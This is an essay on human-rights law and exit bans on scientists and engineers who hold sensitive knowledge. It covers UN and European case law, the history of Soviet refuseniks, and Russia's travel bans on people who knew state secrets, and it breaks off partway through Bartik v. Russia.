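# Exit bans on strategic technologists and the human right to leave one's country

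## The right to leave a country and the limits a state may set

An exit ban is an order that forbids a named person to leave a country. States use exit bans against debtors and criminal suspects. Some have also used them against strategic technologists, meaning scientists, engineers and founders whose knowledge a government treats as important to national security. Soviet authorities refused exit visas to scientists, Russia stopped people who knew state secrets from travelling, and China controls the travel of some AI researchers. If governments ever agree on a treaty that restricts AI development, democracies may come under pressure to impose similar restrictions. Under human rights law, a government may not forbid an engineer to leave the country solely because of what the engineer knows.

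Exit bans are the harshest of several movement controls. A state can require notice of a trip, require official permission before each journey (travel approval), or refuse a passport. It can also allow free travel but forbid certain work or help for foreign employers (a control on work abroad). A state that picks a harsh measure is legally required to explain why a milder one would not be enough.

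### The texts

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. The Declaration was a proclamation, not a treaty. Christian Tomuschat writes in a 2008 introductory note for the UN, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, that governments agreed from the outset to turn its substance into binding law. That took until the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) ("the Covenant"), which entered into force on 23 March 1976.

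Article 12(2) of the Covenant reads: "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." Under Article 12(3), a state may restrict this right only by law, only where necessary to protect a listed aim, and only in a way consistent with the other rights in the Covenant. The listed aims are national security, public order, public health, public morals, and the rights and freedoms of others.

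Article 2 of Protocol No. 4, an additional treaty to the European Convention on Human Rights, repeats the Covenant's sentence about leaving word for word. Its list of permitted aims adds public safety and the prevention of crime, and any restriction must be "necessary in a democratic society". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4* (2025), a case-law digest compiled by the Court's registry, the list is exhaustive and the drafters kept the economic well-being of the country off it. The Covenant's list has no economic aim either. So a government that wants to keep its engineers because they are expensive to train and good for growth cannot justify a restriction on those grounds. It has to rely on national security or another listed aim.

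### The Article 12 test

Article 12(3) is one sentence long, and lawyers now take most of their interpretation of it from *General Comment No. 27* (1999) by the Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors the Covenant. The Committee's general comments explain how it understands particular articles.

The Committee reads the right broadly. A state may not make it depend on why the traveller is leaving or how long they plan to stay away, so Article 12(2) covers a trip to a three-day conference as well as emigration. Foreigners have the right as well as citizens. It includes the choice of destination, although no other state has to let the traveller in. Since hardly anyone can cross a border without papers, it also includes a right to the necessary travel documents, above all a passport.

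A state can violate the right to leave by refusing a passport to a citizen who is already abroad. *Lichtensztejn v. Uruguay* (1983) concerned a Uruguayan who had lived in Mexico since 1974 and whose passport expired in October 1978. The Uruguayan consulate refused to issue a new one, citing only an order from the foreign ministry. Although Mexico issued a substitute document, the Human Rights Committee found that Uruguay had violated Article 12, because another state's help does not relieve a state of its duty.

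Any restriction must be authorized by a statute that sets out the conditions with precise criteria and does not give officials "unfettered discretion". Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Court of Human Rights has said that the law should define which people it covers, what triggers a restriction, who may impose it, and how long it may last. A statute that let a ministry hold back anyone whose departure it thought contrary to the national interest would probably fail this requirement, even before any security justification was considered.

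A restriction with a permitted aim must also be necessary and proportionate. The Human Rights Committee requires it to be appropriate to its protective function, the least intrusive measure that might achieve the result, and proportionate to the interest at stake.

Suppose an engineer knows how a missile guidance system works. An exit ban is appropriate only if it keeps that knowledge in the country, which is doubtful if the engineer has an internet connection. The European Court of Human Rights made much the same point against Russia's bans on people who knew state secrets. The ban must also be the least intrusive means of protecting the secret, so it has to be compared with other measures, such as criminal penalties for disclosure, a duty to report foreign contacts, or a control on work abroad. If any of these would protect the secret equally well, the ban is unlawful. If none would, the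 state must still weigh the harm it expects to prevent against the harm the ban does to this particular person, and delaying a holiday by a month does much less harm than separating someone from a parent for ten years.

Some milder measures may hardly restrict freedom of movement. In a 2018 French case listed in the European Court of Human Rights' guide, elite athletes challenged a rule requiring them to tell the authorities one hour and place each day at which testers could find them. The Court treated this as a matter of privacy and held that Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 did not apply. A duty to give notice of foreign trips is not quite the same, but the case suggests that telling the authorities where one will be is legally very different from needing their permission. A partial ban that lets a person visit only neighbouring countries, or only one region, is still an interference that the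 state must justify.

The Committee also insists that restrictions remain the exception: "the relation between right and restriction, between norm and exception, must not be reversed." A general requirement to get travel approval is hard to reconcile with that, since nobody in the affected group may leave until an official agrees. A narrow rule that covers a few people for a short period is more likely to meet this standard than one that covers a whole profession.

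These requirements apply to each decision as well as to the statute. Officials and courts must apply the law proportionately, and they should act quickly and give the person reasons. Under European case law, a court must also normally be able to review both the lawfulness and the proportionality of a ban, and the authorities must periodically review whether a long restriction is still justified.

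General Comment No. 27 gives an example very close to the case of an engineer stopped at the airport. The Human Rights Committee wrote that a state would not meet the conditions for restricting the right if it prevented people from leaving "merely on the ground that" they hold "State secrets". Restrictions on access to military zones, by contrast, could meet them. The word "merely" leaves a state some room to justify a ban, for example by showing that a particular secret is still sensitive and that this person is likely to pass it on. The Committee did not specify how much evidence would be enough, and much of the later argument about strategic technologists concerns this question.

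Finally, the restriction must be consistent with the other Covenant rights, including equality. A ban that applied only to researchers of a certain national origin or with certain political opinions would violate the Covenant, however strong the security case. The Committee also lists practices that make leaving difficult without a formal ban: demands for supportive statements from employers or relatives, excessive passport fees, long delays, limits on family members travelling together, and harassment of applicants through dismissal or the expulsion of their children from school. A state must justify these under the same test.

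### Restrictions that passed and restrictions that failed

Some exit bans pass the test. In *Peltonen v. Finland* (1994), the Human Rights Committee, with one member dissenting, upheld Finland's refusal to issue a passport to a citizen living in Sweden who had not done military service. Finnish law allowed the refusal, and the Covenant's drafting history showed that its drafters agreed nobody could claim the right to leave in order to avoid national service. Peltonen wanted the passport for holidays and did not allege discrimination.

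*Peltonen* is the most useful of these decisions for a government that wants to restrict a whole category of people. The Committee held that restrictions on people who have yet to do military service are "in principle" necessary for national security and public order, and it did not require proof that Peltonen himself posed a danger. But the analogy with knowledge is weak, because a person can end the first kind of restriction by completing military service, while an engineer has no comparable way to end a restriction based on what he or she knows. The decision also predates General Comment No. 27, which stresses the least intrusive means and gives an explicit example about secrets.

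In *González del Río v. Peru* (1992), the Committee accepted that pending court proceedings can justify keeping someone in the country, but it found a violation because the restriction had lasted seven years with no end in sight.

The Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 1585/2007* (2009), or *Batyrov v. Uzbekistan*, shows how the Committee responds when a state offers no justification for restricting the right to leave. These Views, as the Committee calls its decisions on individual complaints, concerned Zafar Batyrov, who managed a public gas company in western Uzbekistan and was a deputy in two regional assemblies. In late May 2006, Batyrov made an official trip to Ashgabat, the capital of Turkmenistan, at the Turkmen government's invitation to negotiate the transport of natural gas. He crossed at a regular border post, attended two days of talks that ended in a signed protocol,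 and returned through the same post.

In August the authorities arrested Batyrov on charges that included illegal exit. He had allegedly travelled on an expired exit visa and without the consent of the provincial mayor and the chair of a regional parliament, which officials needed before going abroad. Batyrov's daughter, who brought the complaint, replied that the criminal code did not explain how to obtain this consent, that the mayor had been away and an assistant had arranged the departure, and that trips to Turkmenistan required no exit visa. A district court convicted Batyrov of illegal exit, tax evasion and abuse of office, and sentenced him to five years in prison.

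Uzbekistan told the Committee that the evidence had established Batyrov's guilt, and it described further convictions from 2007. It did not explain why officials needed permission to leave or what danger this trip had posed. Because the state had provided nothing to show that the restriction was necessary or proportionate, the Committee found a violation of Article 12(2) and (3). It held that Uzbekistan owed Batyrov a remedy, including compensation, and had to bring its exit law into line with the Covenant. It declared the complaints about the fairness of the trial inadmissible.

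*Batyrov* concerned the permission officials needed to leave the country, and nobody alleged that the gas manager knew a secret. The case is useful for the engineer's because once a person shows that the state has restricted their travel, the state must justify the restriction. It cannot justify the exit law by proving that the traveller broke it.

The Human Rights Committee applied the same reasoning in *Ruzimatov v. Turkmenistan* (*Communication No. 3285/2019*, 2022). Officers stopped Rashid Ruzimatov at Ashgabat airport in February 2003. His wife found that she was also under an exit ban, and their son, who lived in Russia, could not leave after a visit in 2014. The family made some 40 appeals. In December 2017 an ombudsman finally told them that the National Security Committee had issued the ban, but nobody ever told them why. They suspected that it was linked to the prosecution of a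 son-in-law and based on a clause in the migration law that allowed bans in the interests of "national security", a term the law did not define. Turkmenistan did not reply to the UN Committee, which ruled against it.

Both states lost more or less by default. Their losses make the rule on justification look firm, but leave open how the Committee would treat a government that presented a detailed security case specific to the individual, as a competent democracy presumably would.

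### Derogation

A state that cannot meet the Article 12 test has one further option, derogation, which is the formal, temporary suspension of some Covenant rights in a declared public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Article 4 of the Covenant forbids derogation from some rights, including freedom from torture and from slavery, but not from the right to leave. Armenia derogated from Article 12 twice in 2020, according to its notices reproduced in *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. It declared a 30-day state of emergency over the coronavirus on 16 March and notified the UN Secretary-General that it was derogating from Article 12 and two other articles. It reported the extensions roughly monthly, then announced that the Covenant was in full force again from 11 September. On 27 September it declared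 martial law over the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh and derogated from Article 12 again.

European law also allows derogation from the right to leave, to the extent that the situation strictly requires. The European Court of Human Rights accepts only measures with a strong enough link to the emergency. In a 2024 case, France had used emergency powers enacted after terrorist attacks to impose home curfews on two activists around a climate summit. The Court accepted the link for one activist but not for the other, because radical political views were not enough to show a risk of disorder. A standing control on people with sensitive knowledge would be hard to justify as a derogation, because the government would have to claim, for as long as the control lasted, that the life of the nation was at stake.

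### Who is bound, and by what

The Covenant is a treaty and binds its parties, which numbered 175 in December 2025. The Committee's Views and general comments have less force. Tomuschat writes that Views are not legally binding, but that states should respond to them in good faith because the procedure would otherwise make no sense. In *Ruzimatov*, the Committee asked Turkmenistan to report within 180 days on what it had done, but it cannot compel an answer. General comments are authoritative explanations, not legislation. Article 12(3) does not contain the phrase "least intrusive", and a government could object on that ground. But it does contain the word "necessary", and it is hard to call a ban necessary when a milder measure would achieve the same thing. Unlike the Committee's Views, judgments of the European Court bind the state that loses.

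The Soviet Union ratified the Covenant in 1973 and was bound by Article 12 when the treaty took effect in 1976. It accepted the complaints procedure, which is in a separate Optional Protocol, only in 1991. Russia remains a party to the Covenant. Tomuschat cites its constitution as one that ranks the Covenant at or near the level of constitutional law, but warns that national judges often hesitate to put such treaties above ordinary statutes. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention in September 2022.

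China signed the Covenant on 5 October 1998, according to the table *China Ratification History*, but had not ratified it as of December 2025. Signing obliges a state not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but it does not make Article 12 binding. A Chinese researcher under an exit ban therefore cannot bring a complaint to the Committee, and critics of the ban have to argue from the Universal Declaration or Chinese law.

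The United States has ratified the Covenant, but with a declaration that it is not self-executing, so American courts will not apply it directly unless Congress passes a law to give it effect. The country is still bound internationally, but an American engineer who wanted to fight an exit ban in court would have to rely on the US Constitution and on statutes.

The United Kingdom is a party to the Covenant but, like Greece, Switzerland and Turkey, has never ratified Protocol No. 4. If British officials stopped an engineer at Heathrow, the engineer could not invoke the Protocol before the European Court, but Article 12 of the Covenant would still bind the British government.

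## Soviet scientists refused exit visas, 1967–1991

When the Soviet Union ratified the Covenant in 1973, its officials were already refusing scientists' requests to emigrate, often on the ground that the scientists knew state secrets. These applicants became known as refuseniks. Most were Jews who had applied to go to Israel, which more Soviet Jews wanted to do after Israel won the war of June 1967. Many left within a few years, but Benjamin Bogomolny was repeatedly refused for 22 years and was listed in the *Guinness Book of World Records*.

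The Soviet state treated emigration as a privilege. *Who Were the Refuseniks?*, by the historian Alexandra Zborovsky, reports that after the Second World War the state accepted only two reasons for leaving: return to a national homeland and reunion with relatives abroad. A Jewish engineer who wanted to live in Boston therefore applied to join real or invented relatives in Israel.

On 10 June 1968 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a note on whom to let emigrate. The former refusenik Yuli Kosharovsky describes it in the Wende Museum's *The Struggle for Aliya and Survival as Refuseniks*, part of an online history of the emigration movement. Officials at first meant to give exit visas only to elderly people without specialized education, which ruled out a young chemist whatever the chemist had worked on.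 They made an exception for nationalists and "religious fanatics" whom they thought a bad influence on others. The KGB later let a wider range of people leave because of pressure from abroad, but people with degrees still faced extra obstacles. Zborovsky likewise finds that refusals appeared when applicants became younger, better educated and more urban.

### Applying to OVIR

Applicants submitted their papers to the local Office of Visas and Registration (OVIR, from its Russian initials), part of the interior ministry. The first paper was an invitation from Israel. The physicist Aleksandr Voronel told Kosharovsky, in the Wende Museum's chapter *Seminars*, that five invitations from a friend reached him only after another activist had obtained an official one for him through the Dutch embassy.

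Applicants also had to submit a character reference from their employer and their parents' approval. Zborovsky writes that supervisors would write the reference only for people who agreed to resign "voluntarily". The visa and the compulsory loss of Soviet citizenship cost 700 to 800 roubles a person, at least a month's pay for a highly skilled professional.

Each document required for an exit visa gave somebody a chance to block the application. A Chronicle of Current Events, an underground bulletin on human rights, reported several cases in 1979. Leonid Varvak, a Kiev scientist with severe diabetes, hoped for treatment in the West. OVIR, the visa office, would not take his papers because his mother-in-law had not agreed to her daughter's departure. A notary's office then refused to forward his letter to his mother-in-law, citing instructions against letters that mentioned Israel or OVIR.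 OVIR gave way a week after Varvak handed a complaint to a judge. In Moscow, Yevgeny Gabovich asked the director of his institute to certify that nobody there had financial claims against him. The director dismissed him the same day, citing staff cuts. Gabovich sued and eventually got a research post back.

OVIR, the Soviet visa office, rarely explained its refusals. Zborovsky lists the usual grounds as access to state secrets, insufficient proof of kinship, a parent's objection, and the statement that departure was "not feasible". Officials told some applicants to try again in six months and others in five years.

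Officials could also give new grounds for refusal when the old ones expired. *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978*, another report in the *Chronicle*, describes the case of the poet Viktor Nekipelov. Officials first demanded proof that the man who had invited him was his twin brother, and added that his father opposed the move. In March 1978 they told him to wait because his son was in the army. The army discharged the son in May. On 31 July a colonel told Nekipelov that the refusal was now on security grounds. Nekipelov replied that the authorities knew he had never had access to a state secret.

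### Life after an application

Scientists' punishment began when they applied for an exit visa. Chemistry World (1987) reported that they were dismissed, sometimes on the same day, and then lost access to laboratories, computers and specialist libraries. They were often banned from publishing altogether, and many lost their doctoral degrees. Soviet colleagues might not be allowed to quote their work.

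The state pushed applicants out of their jobs, declined to rehire them and could then prosecute them for parasitism, the offence of being unemployed. So physicists took work as janitors and lift operators. Yuri Magarshack, who had headed a laboratory in Leningrad, worked as a lifeguard for part of his 11 years as a refusenik, according to Barbara Spector's *Refuseniks Celebrate New Triumphs, Face New Hurdles*.

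Not every scientist who applied to leave was dismissed. Armen Khachaturyan, a physicist who applied in 1981, kept his institute job and full salary, but the Academy of Sciences removed him from three scientific councils, barred him from conferences and opened his mail. His ballot for the American Physical Society's election reached him three months after the vote. Colleagues became afraid to talk to him. These measures probably protected no secrets, since he still worked inside a Soviet institute.

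Relatives suffered too. Boris Kalendaryov applied to leave with his parents in 1973. His Leningrad institute expelled him in 1976, and the army then called him up. The recruiting office would consider a deferment if OVIR certified that he had applied to leave, but OVIR would not do so. In May 1979 a court sentenced him to two years in a camp for evading service. OVIR said it objected to his departure because of an enterprise that his mother had left in 1973, though the enterprise itself had no objection.

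### How old were the secrets?

Most of what is known about visa refusals on secrecy grounds comes from the scientists and their supporters, who had good reason to play down secret work. Two of the best-known refuseniks still admitted doing some.

Benjamin Levich, a theoretical physicist, was a corresponding member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the junior of its two ranks. He applied for an exit visa in February 1972, and officials told him he knew government secrets. After leaving the Soviet Union, he told Physics Today that he had written 18 or 19 secret reports, none later than 1949 (*Benjamin Levich gets Einstein chair at CCNY*). The newest was about 23 years old when he applied and 29 when he left in late 1978.

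Some weapons data stay sensitive for decades, so age alone does not show whether a scientist's knowledge was still dangerous. Officials' treatment of Benjamin Levich is better evidence. Colin Shindler reports in *Professor Benjamin Levich* that Levich stopped protesting for a year on an unwritten understanding that he could leave in 1976. Officials then told him the promise had been a mistake. A government that believed his knowledge was dangerous would have had little reason to offer him an exit in return for silence.

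Naum Meiman, a mathematician, had done classified calculations for the Soviet nuclear weapons programme under the physicist Lev Landau. In an open letter to Mikhail Gorbachev, which *Physics Today* printed in February 1986, Meiman called them auxiliary and long obsolete. He moved to another institute in 1955, did no sensitive work there, and applied for an exit visa 20 years later. Andrei Sakharov assured American scientists in 1977 that Meiman held no secret information. Sakharov was a fellow dissident by then, but few people were better placed to judge, because he had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

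The authorities also refused an exit visa on security grounds to Meiman's wife, Inna Kitrosskaya, an English teacher with a tumour near her spine that Soviet doctors could not treat. Meiman asked the national emigration chief to let her go without him. The chief told her that she had been married to Meiman too long and was now a security risk herself. They had married in 1981, 26 years after his last secret work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *One of the Cruelest Cases*, the authorities let her leave in early 1987, and she died in Washington three weeks later. They did not let Meiman attend the funeral. That autumn, aged 76, he was still waiting for permission to leave.

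Soviet officials may have had no secret to protect when they refused Aleksandr Lerner an exit visa. He headed a department at the Academy of Sciences that worked on the control of large systems, a subject with obvious military uses, and lost the post when he applied to emigrate in 1971. Officials refused him several times on grounds of secrecy, although his work supervisor had testified to the KGB that he knew no secrets, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Professor Alexander Lerner Receives Permission to Emigrate* (1987).

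Before Lerner applied to emigrate, the Soviet government had let him attend conferences in France, Italy, the United States and Japan. By his own count he had been abroad 26 times, and he could have passed on a secret on any of those trips. An official might have answered that a traveller with a family in Moscow has a strong reason to come home and keep quiet, which an emigrant lacks. But that argument is about loyalty, and it would apply to anyone with useful knowledge, published or not.

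Mark Azbel, a solid-state physicist, seems to have deliberately avoided military work. According to a biography on the website Jewish Heroes, he turned down a job with Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, once he learned that it involved military research. He applied for an exit visa in December 1972. When he asked OVIR why it had refused him, an official replied that the state considered his departure "undesirable". His fellow refusenik Dan Roginskii, however, said that secrecy was the formal ground for refusing a group that included Azbel. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because refuseniks seldom got reasons in writing.

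Azbel and Roginskii were among seven scientists who began a hunger strike in Moscow on 10 June 1973, just before the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev visited the United States. Another striker, Anatoly Libgober, received his exit visa during the strike, and Roginskii received his three months after the strike. If secrecy was the formal ground for refusing all seven, as Roginskii said, it is difficult to explain why Libgober stopped being a security risk within two weeks.

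OVIR refused Vitaly Rubin, a scholar of ancient China, saying he might have secrets about China, according to The New Republic's *Life Among the Refuseniks*. An official told the mathematician Israel Gohberg that he would take abroad his own knowledge and that of his pupils, teachers and collaborators. Shindler points out in *The Struggle of Intellectual and Professional Soviet Jews* that all their work was in print. The official objected to losing what Gohberg knew, whether or not any of it was secret.

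### The scientists' seminars

Scientists without laboratories feared falling behind, and in April 1972 Voronel started a weekly physics seminar in his Moscow flat. He had first checked the criminal code with the human rights campaigner Valery Chalidze and found nothing that prohibited scientific activity. Lerner opened a seminar on control systems and on mathematics in medicine that summer. Rubin started one on the humanities in the autumn, and Kosharovsky followed with one for engineers.

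Some refuseniks objected that people fighting to leave should not spend their time on physics. Azbel, who took over Voronel's seminar after Voronel left in December 1974, allowed no talk of emigration until the formal session had ended. He then reminded guests that the KGB was recording, and people wrote anything private on children's erasable slates.

Foreign scientists began to visit. The organizers planned an international meeting for July 1974 and received about 150 papers, more than 120 of them from abroad. The dates coincided with President Nixon's visit to Moscow, and the authorities refused visas to the foreign guests and held the organizers until Nixon had gone. A second meeting went ahead in April 1977. In 1980 the Soviet Union admitted 24 Western scientists who wanted to attend another and turned away 19, with no pattern the scientists could detect, according to the Jewish Telegraphic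 Agency's *19 Western Scientists Refused Visas to Attend Confab in Moscow* (1980). Later that year the KGB arrested Viktor Brailovsky, who had become the host, and a court sent him into internal exile. Officers closed Lerner's seminar in 1981.

For years, scientists whom officials had refused exit visas because of what they knew discussed physics with leading Western physicists in private flats. Physics Today's *Some Soviet physicists continue emigration effort* reported in September 1973 that Azbel and Voronel were lecturing by telephone to students at Tel Aviv University. The KGB could tap calls and bug living rooms more easily in Moscow than in Israel, so refusing visas may have deterred some disclosures. But even before the internet, it was a poor way to keep knowledge inside the country.

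### The number of refuseniks

In 1968 only 229 Soviet Jews obtained exit visas. *Chronology*, by Kosharovsky and Wurtman, cites a US State Department estimate of about 31,500 emigrants in 1972 and a figure of 34,750 for 1973 from diplomats in Moscow. Few of these emigrants came from Moscow or Leningrad. Emigration fell in the mid-1970s and then recovered. The Christian Science Monitor's *Refusenik* gives 4,800 visas for the peak month, October 1979, and 500 for August 1981. Only about 1,000 people left in all of 1986.

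Both sides misused the figures on refusals. In June 1973 Brezhnev told American legislators that 95 per cent of Soviet Jews were free to leave. *Brezhnev's Figures on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, a State Department memorandum written that month by Theodore Eliot, concluded that Soviet officials had probably reached this number by counting only applications they had agreed to process. Brezhnev himself mentioned 177 cases, probably families, who had "not applied" for security reasons, so the secrecy cases were among those missing from the statistic.

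Campaigners, by contrast, overstated the number of refuseniks. In 1984 Leon Dulzin, chairman of the World Zionist Executive, cited 642,000 applications and 261,000 departures since 1971 and said the rest were still waiting, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dulzin Raps Gromyko for Mis-statement* (1984). A 1987 call to protest gave a figure of more than 400,000 refuseniks. Zborovsky thinks American campaigners confused refuseniks with Soviet Jews in general. She concludes that the number of people refused probably never exceeded 12,000. The fullest list, which the Anti-Defamation League published in 1987, has about 11,000 names.

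An earlier count fits that estimate. In 1981 the Boston group Action for Soviet Jewry had a list of 1,000 families and suspected that there were 2,000 more. At three or four people per family, those 3,000 families would be 9,000 to 12,000 people. The estimate is best read as the number waiting at any one time, since many people left after an initial refusal and others took their place. Refusal was close to normal among physicists. Azbel wrote in 1978 that he knew hardly any emigrant physicists who had never been refused.

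### Why officials refused

Secrecy was sometimes a real concern, as the cases of Levich and Meiman suggest, but it cannot explain the general pattern. According to Zborovsky's summary, historians have also proposed that the state wanted to prevent a brain drain, discourage Volga Germans and Armenians from demanding to emigrate too, and show strength to Washington as relations got worse.

The most direct evidence is for the fear of losing skilled people. It fits the 1968 note and the reason officials gave Gohberg. When the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed emigration on 20 March 1973, Andropov complained that applications were now coming "even from academicians". Regional emigration figures also support this explanation, though less clearly. A table in a document at the Reagan Library lists 8,395 emigrants in 1975. The Russian republic, which included Moscow and Leningrad,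 had 37.6 per cent of Soviet Jews but supplied only 8.35 per cent of these emigrants, while Central Asia had 7.3 per cent and supplied 28.4 per cent. Differences in the desire to leave may explain part of the gap, since Jews outside the big Russian cities tended to be more religious and more Zionist.

In *Hostages of scientific freedom in the USSR*, a guest comment for *Physics Today*, Azbel rejected the brain-drain explanation. He argued that Soviet scientists enjoyed such high relative pay and prestige that few would leave if the state allowed reasonable freedom. In his view, officials feared choice itself, because scientists who could leave would be harder to control. They punished applicants to frighten everyone else and rewarded loyal scientists. Hardly any of his Landau Institute colleagues had gone abroad before he applied, and afterwards almost all of them became frequent guests in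 the West.

His argument shows that a brain drain was avoidable, but officials may still have feared one because they wrongly believed that thousands would follow. The two explanations are also compatible, because a state that frightens people out of applying to leave keeps both its experts and its control over them.

There is also good evidence that Soviet authorities bargained with applicants as well as with Washington. In May 1979 a KGB officer in Kiev promised Yelena Oleinik a visa within a month if she gave up her activism. Levich had received much the same offer.

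### The education tax and Jackson–Vanik

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging emigrants for their higher education. The tax fell hardest on those with advanced degrees. It came to more than ten years' salary in some cases, according to The Forward. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, held a special session on the tax on 23 August.

The tax, unlike a refusal on secrecy grounds, openly treated the emigrant's training as a loss to the state. Because it set a price, a foreign donor could in principle pay for a physicist to leave. For an applicant who had lost both job and savings, the tax had the same effect as a refusal.

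In Washington, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the trade bill. It denied normal tariff treatment and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, although the president could waive the rule in return for assurances. The threat had an effect well before the amendment became law in January 1975. At the Politburo meeting of March 1973, Brezhnev proposed suspending the education tax at least until after his American trip and demanded that officials stop collecting it. In June he told senators that the tax now applied only to some young people, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Brezhnev Keeps Nixon Waiting 90 Mins While Discussing Jewish Issue with Sens* (1973).

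It is much harder to say whether the amendment did any good after that. Its critics can point out that the Soviets repudiated the understanding Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had reached with Jackson about future Soviet conduct, and that emigration in 1975 was far below its 1973 level. Kissinger had told the Senate Finance Committee to take the understanding on "faith", because the Soviets would repudiate any public claim of an agreement. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* describes a letter in which Gromyko denied giving any assurances and insisted on non-interference in internal affairs.

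However, the fall began before the amendment became law. Immigration to Israel from all countries dropped from about 59,000 in 1973 to 32,000 in 1974. The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 may have contributed, and according to the biography of Azbel, the authorities suspended visas after the war. Supporters of the amendment can also point out that departures peaked in 1979, while the law was in force.

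The totals give little support to either side. The amendment stayed in place through the peak of 1979, the collapse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the recovery under Gorbachev, so emigration must have depended heavily on something else, most plausibly the general state of relations with Washington. Appeals from Congress did little when those relations were bad. In July 1983 a visiting House delegation delivered a letter on Jewish emigration that a group of members of Congress had addressed to Andropov, then the Soviet leader, but emigration stayed low for another three years. The Bukovsky Archive's *Jewish emigration* includes the letter among its Soviet papers.

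The amendment's clearest success was getting the education tax dropped. The demand was specific, the trade benefit was still on offer, and Brezhnev could comply quietly. The later demand for freer emigration was vaguer, and meeting it would have looked like submission to an American law.

### Helsinki and the scientists' boycotts

In August 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement rather than a treaty, with the United States, Canada and nearly all of Europe. The signatories promised to handle requests for family reunion in a humanitarian spirit, to keep fees moderate, and not to change people's rights because they had applied. The Act contained no general right to emigrate, but the last promise applied directly to the practice of firing people who asked to leave, and family reunion was already the ground on which most Soviet Jews had to apply.

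Soviet citizens formed an unofficial Helsinki Group to monitor whether the promises were kept. By 1982 the authorities had jailed or exiled every member except Meiman, and the group disbanded. Others invoked the Covenant. When the geophysicist Josif Dyadkin asked to visit friends in Czechoslovakia in 1979, his institute confirmed that he had done no secret work but objected to his political and religious remarks. Dyadkin quoted a Soviet representative who had told the Human Rights Committee that citizens could rely on the Covenant in court. OVIR let his wife go but refused him for "anti-Soviet conversations", a ground that would have failed the first step of the Article 12 test.

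Soviet officials and senior academicians wanted invitations, joint projects and prestige from foreign scientists, who disagreed about how to use this leverage. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint symposia with its Soviet counterpart to protest the treatment of dissident scientists. Others, such as the Harvard physicist Bertrand Halperin, went to official meetings and made a side trip to the refuseniks' seminar. Azbel thought that neither policy would work without a clear demand, because the Soviets had no reason to change if contact continued and did not know what would restore it if it stopped. He advised Western scientists to make further contact conditional on a particular person's release, to set this condition before a court passed sentence, and to let both sides save face.

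The British physicist John Ziman, writing in the London Review of Books, preferred to bar individual Soviet scientists from Western laboratories and conferences if they had personally helped to persecute colleagues, because these people valued foreign travel. Khachaturyan's experience gives Ziman's reasoning some support. A vice-president of the Soviet Academy ordered Khachaturyan's dismissal after his family went on hunger strike, then changed his mind when protests arrived from France, Britain and the United States. Khachaturyan thought the Academy's leaders did not want anything to spoil their trips to the West.

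Several scientists credited foreign colleagues with their release. The biologist Alexander Goldfarb, whom officials had first refused a visa over supposed military secrets, said so in a talk at MIT that The Harvard Crimson reported in October 1975. Ziman was more cautious about Azbel and left open whether the 1977 symposium had won him his visa that summer. The KGB may simply have wanted a troublesome organizer out of the country. Pressure from foreign colleagues also worked best for people with reputations abroad, which most refuseniks lacked.

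The large releases came under Gorbachev. By the end of 1987, about 7,000 refuseniks had permission to leave. Lerner received his that December, although earlier in the year Soviet officials had put him on a list of people who would never leave. He told reporters in New York that Gorbachev was letting Jews go because he needed Western cooperation for the economy, and "the cheapest price for this is Jews" (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Esteemed Scientist Insists Every Jew Wants to Leave USSR*).

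Applicants refused on secrecy grounds were among the last allowed to leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Fateful Call Ends 5-Year Wait* (1987) noted that many people who had applied in the early 1970s were still being refused, usually because of secrets, while later applicants who had never done secret work were leaving. As a result, the people with the oldest knowledge were waiting longest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), the authorities told Kosharovsky, a radio engineer who had been trying to leave since 1971, and more than 40 others in late 1988 that past work with security implications no longer barred them. In 1991 the Soviet Union passed an exit law that kept secrecy as a ground for refusal, and Russia continued to use that ground after the Soviet Union dissolved.

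## Russia's travel bans on people who knew state secrets

The Soviet exit law of May 1991 let people appeal if officials refused them the travel passport they needed to go abroad on the grounds that they knew state secrets. According to the summary in the European Court of Human Rights' *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), they could go first to a government commission and then to a court. Employers had to warn new staff about the travel restriction and sign a contract with them before showing them anything secret.

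In August 1996, Russia replaced this law with its own, which still applies. It covers people who have seen information in the top two of Russia's three secrecy grades ("especially important" and "top secret") and have signed a contract that provides for a travel restriction. A ban can last up to five years from the day the person last saw such information, and an interagency commission can extend it to ten.

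The new law broke a promise Russia had made while seeking to join the Council of Europe, whose members are bound by the European Convention. In January 1996 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly recorded that Russia intended to stop restricting the foreign travel of people who knew state secrets, "with immediate effect", except where member states generally accepted such restrictions. Russia joined on 28 February, and less than six months later it passed the law, which kept the bans.

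### Bartik v. Russia

In 1977 Arkadiy Bartik started work at Raduga, a state design bureau that developed rocket and space devices. He signed three secrecy undertakings there. In the first, he promised not to disclose classified information. The second, in 1989, also forbade him to contact foreigners without permission and informed him that he could travel abroad only as the regulations allowed. The third, in 1994, had no travel clause. It required him to report contacts with relatives abroad and, if he left the job, to continue keeping secrets and reporting any attempt to obtain them from him.

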